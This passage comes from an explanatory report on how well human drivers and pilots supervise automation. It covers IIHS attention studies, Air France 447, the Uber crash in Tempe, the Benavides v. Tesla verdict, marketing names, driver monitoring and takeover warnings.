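The boxes raised drivers' ratings of their own situation awareness the most, and better awareness seemed to explain why the displays improved takeovers. The planned path increased trust more than the boxes did. A missing box can reveal a mistake while the driver still has time to act, but only if the driver notices that it is missing. The drivers in this study were 23 to 42 years old. They met six failures in one session, so they had far more reason to look for missing boxes than someone whose car has worked perfectly for a year.

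### Attention under partial automation

In a study published in 2020, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, had 20 volunteers drive cars with different assistance systems for a month. Those driving a Volvo that combined lane centring with adaptive cruise control were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the start. Once they were used to the system, they were also over 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

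Another IIHS study, from 2024, followed 14 people who had not used Tesla's Autopilot before. They drove more than 12,000 miles with it and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. With practice they responded faster, so fewer warnings escalated, but they also looked away and did other things more often just before and after a warning. Their faster responses therefore aren't evidence that they had learned to supervise the system.

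Both studies were small. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some earlier studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more under partial automation, but others did not.

Drivers' beliefs about these systems are also worrying. In a 2022 IIHS survey of about 600 regular users of three Level 2 systems, 53 per cent of those with General Motors' Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, as did 42 per cent of Autopilot users and 12 per cent of users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist.

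If drivers supervised well, cars with partial automation might be expected to crash less. In July 2024 IIHS and an affiliated institute reported finding no convincing evidence of this in Nissan and BMW models. Nissans with partial automation did have lower crash rates than those without, but the difference also appeared on slower roads, where drivers would seldom have used it. Better headlights or more careful owners might explain the difference. The studies don't show that partial automation causes crashes either. It could prevent a few crashes in normal driving and lead to about as many through driver inattention.

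### Air France Flight 447

Pilots have far more training than drivers, but they can still lose track of what an aircraft is doing. On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the computers turned off the protection that normally prevents a stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

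According to the final report that France's accident investigators published in 2012, the captain was resting, and one of the two co-pilots took the controls almost immediately. He pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. Correct airspeed readings returned within about a minute. The stall warning sounded continuously for almost a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall, so they never lowered the nose far enough to recover.

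This would count as an excellent takeover if judged only by takeover time. It failed because the pilot didn't understand the situation, and the equipment made it harder to understand. At very low measured speeds, the computers treated the readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

The investigators also found that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. This closely fits Bainbridge's account, because the autopilot normally did this work and disconnected only when it had become unusually hard. On Asiana Flight 214, by contrast, the pilots were confused about the automation's mode and didn't realise that they had anything to take over. In 2013 the FAA urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. This helps pilots keep their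 skills, but an ordinary flight offers little chance to practise handling a rare combination of failures.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The software was driving at about 45 mph with a safety driver behind the wheel. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement and predicted her path again.

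The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting, to avoid braking for false alarms. The warning therefore sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 4 metres away, which was too late for anyone to take over.

The NTSB concluded that the safety driver would probably have seen Herzberg in time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had not been looking at her phone. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one some months earlier, and it rarely checked the recordings from its driver-facing cameras.

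Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation. A supervisor can therefore be held responsible even when investigators find that the company had made supervising harder.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025 an American jury divided the responsibility differently for a crash in Key Largo, Florida. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S there with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

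McGee had also kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. Tesla blamed him entirely, but the jurors found the company 33 per cent responsible. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* reports that they awarded Angulo and the estate of Benavides a total of $42.6 million in compensation, plus another $200 million. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* identifies the $200 million as punitive damages. It also says the jury decided that the design and rollout of Autopilot had helped to make McGee's inattention possible, and that Tesla had reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement.

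In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla also argues that a pretrial agreement limits punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). That limit would reduce the total to about $170 million.

The appeal is about what a maker owes an inattentive supervisor. In September, Curley (2026) reported in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* that the plaintiffs argue jurors had enough evidence to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety. Business groups supporting Tesla object to any duty to fit features that are not industry standard, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). On 9 November, Curley (2026) reported in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* Tesla's argument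 that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash. The court had not ruled by early December.

The jury's figure of 33 per cent is a judgement about one crash and doesn't measure how much Autopilot reduces attention. But the verdict bears out Canellas and Haga's argument that an American court can hold the maker of a Level 2 system liable.

### Product names and California's action

The name of a system may affect how closely people think they have to watch it. In a survey published in 2019, IIHS gave more than 2,000 drivers the names of five Level 2 systems without naming the makers. For "Autopilot", 48 per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with no more than about a third for any other name. The survey measured drivers' beliefs about the name; an actual aircraft autopilot leaves the pilot in charge.

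California has acted on this concern twice. A state law in force since 2023 forbids makers and dealers to name or market a partly automated feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think it makes the car autonomous. In December 2025 the state's DMV adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" had been misleading, and threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars there for 30 days. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the "Full Self-Driving" name, and it stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing. This allowed it to avoid the suspension, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

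A clearer name will probably help new buyers most, but it is unlikely to solve the problem alone. In the 2022 survey, Super Cruise users were even more willing than Autopilot users to treat their cars as self-driving. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, and months of uneventful trips with nothing to do may affect what they believe about the car more than its name does.

### Driver monitoring

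Carmakers can also check whether the driver is watching. The older method measures small forces on the steering wheel, which shows only that a hand is there. A camera can follow the driver's eyes and head, so it can detect someone looking at a phone. Since July 2026 all new cars in the European Union have needed a system that warns distracted drivers.

Driver monitoring varies widely in quality. In March 2024 IIHS rated the safeguards on 14 partly automated systems, including how well they monitored drivers and how they responded to inattention. It rated eleven poor, two marginal and one acceptable. Tesla had recalled more than two million American cars three months earlier to add stronger Autopilot alerts, but NHTSA opened an inquiry into that remedy in April 2024 after further crashes. In its earlier investigation the agency had examined 59 Autopilot crashes in which the hazard was visible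 for at least five seconds beforehand, and for ten seconds or more in 19 of them. Those drivers had time to react with ordinary reflexes, so an alert that made them look up early enough might have been sufficient.

Drivers who are watching the road may still fail to take over, so tracking their eyes is not enough to test whether they can. Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo tested this on a track in 2018 with 76 drivers, who supervised a car that steered well until it met an obstacle it could not handle. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 28 per cent crashed into the obstacle. Many said afterwards that they had expected the car to deal with it.

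### Earlier warnings

A Level 3 system has to warn the driver, so its designers must decide how early. Liang and colleagues reviewed experiments that suggested a warning of 5 to 15 seconds. Where they could calculate the average takeover time, it was 2.65 seconds, and the suggested warning left another 6 seconds for the driver to understand the scene and manoeuvre. At 110 km/h, a car covers about 265 metres in those 8.65 seconds.

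A map can easily give that much notice of the end of a motorway or planned roadworks, but such notice is often impossible when a load has just fallen off a lorry. Drivers may also take very early warnings for false alarms and ignore them. Liang and colleagues therefore favour warnings that adapt to the driver, giving more time to someone who is reading than to someone watching the road. Such a system would have to predict each driver's takeover time, and they describe the use of cameras for this as still "emerging".

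Another approach is to keep drivers informed before any takeover request. In a simulator experiment in *Buzz Buzz* (Pandey, 2021), people playing a game answered more questions about the traffic correctly when they received vibrations that represented road conditions. They also looked up less often. The experiment tested awareness, not takeovers, so it doesn't show that they would have driven better.

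All these warnings require the software to detect that something is wrong. At Level 2, the failures that most need a supervisor are often ones the software has missed, so designing it to warn earlier does not help with them.

### Cars that stop by themselves

A car can stop itself if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. Mercedes-Benz designed Drive Pilot to do this after ten seconds. Stopping prevents the worst outcome of a missed request, a moving car that nobody is driving. It helps most when the driver is asleep or ill, and it doesn't depend on anyone's skill. But a car that stops in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle for the traffic behind it, and it can't stop for a hazard it hasn't detected.

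Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, and gave an aircraft in flight as an example of where it isn't. The recommendation suits a parking assistant. The nearest equivalent for an aircraft is emergency autoland. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge said the response must be automatic and reliable, and that nobody should build the system if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

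Designers can also reverse the roles, so that the person drives and the machine supervises. *Toward AI Standardization* (Huang, Lo et al., 2025) includes this as one of three roles for AI in vehicles, a "Guardian" that takes control only in an emergency. The framework is a proposal, but automatic emergency braking already works this way. IIHS has found that it roughly halves the rate at which cars run into the vehicle in front, a much clearer benefit than anyone has shown for partial automation. The driver stays in practice by continuing to drive, while the machine does the monitoring, which people do badly.

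The car in Tempe had such a system, made by Volvo, but Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving so that the two would not interfere. Volvo later simulated the crash with the system on, varying how Herzberg might have moved. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.
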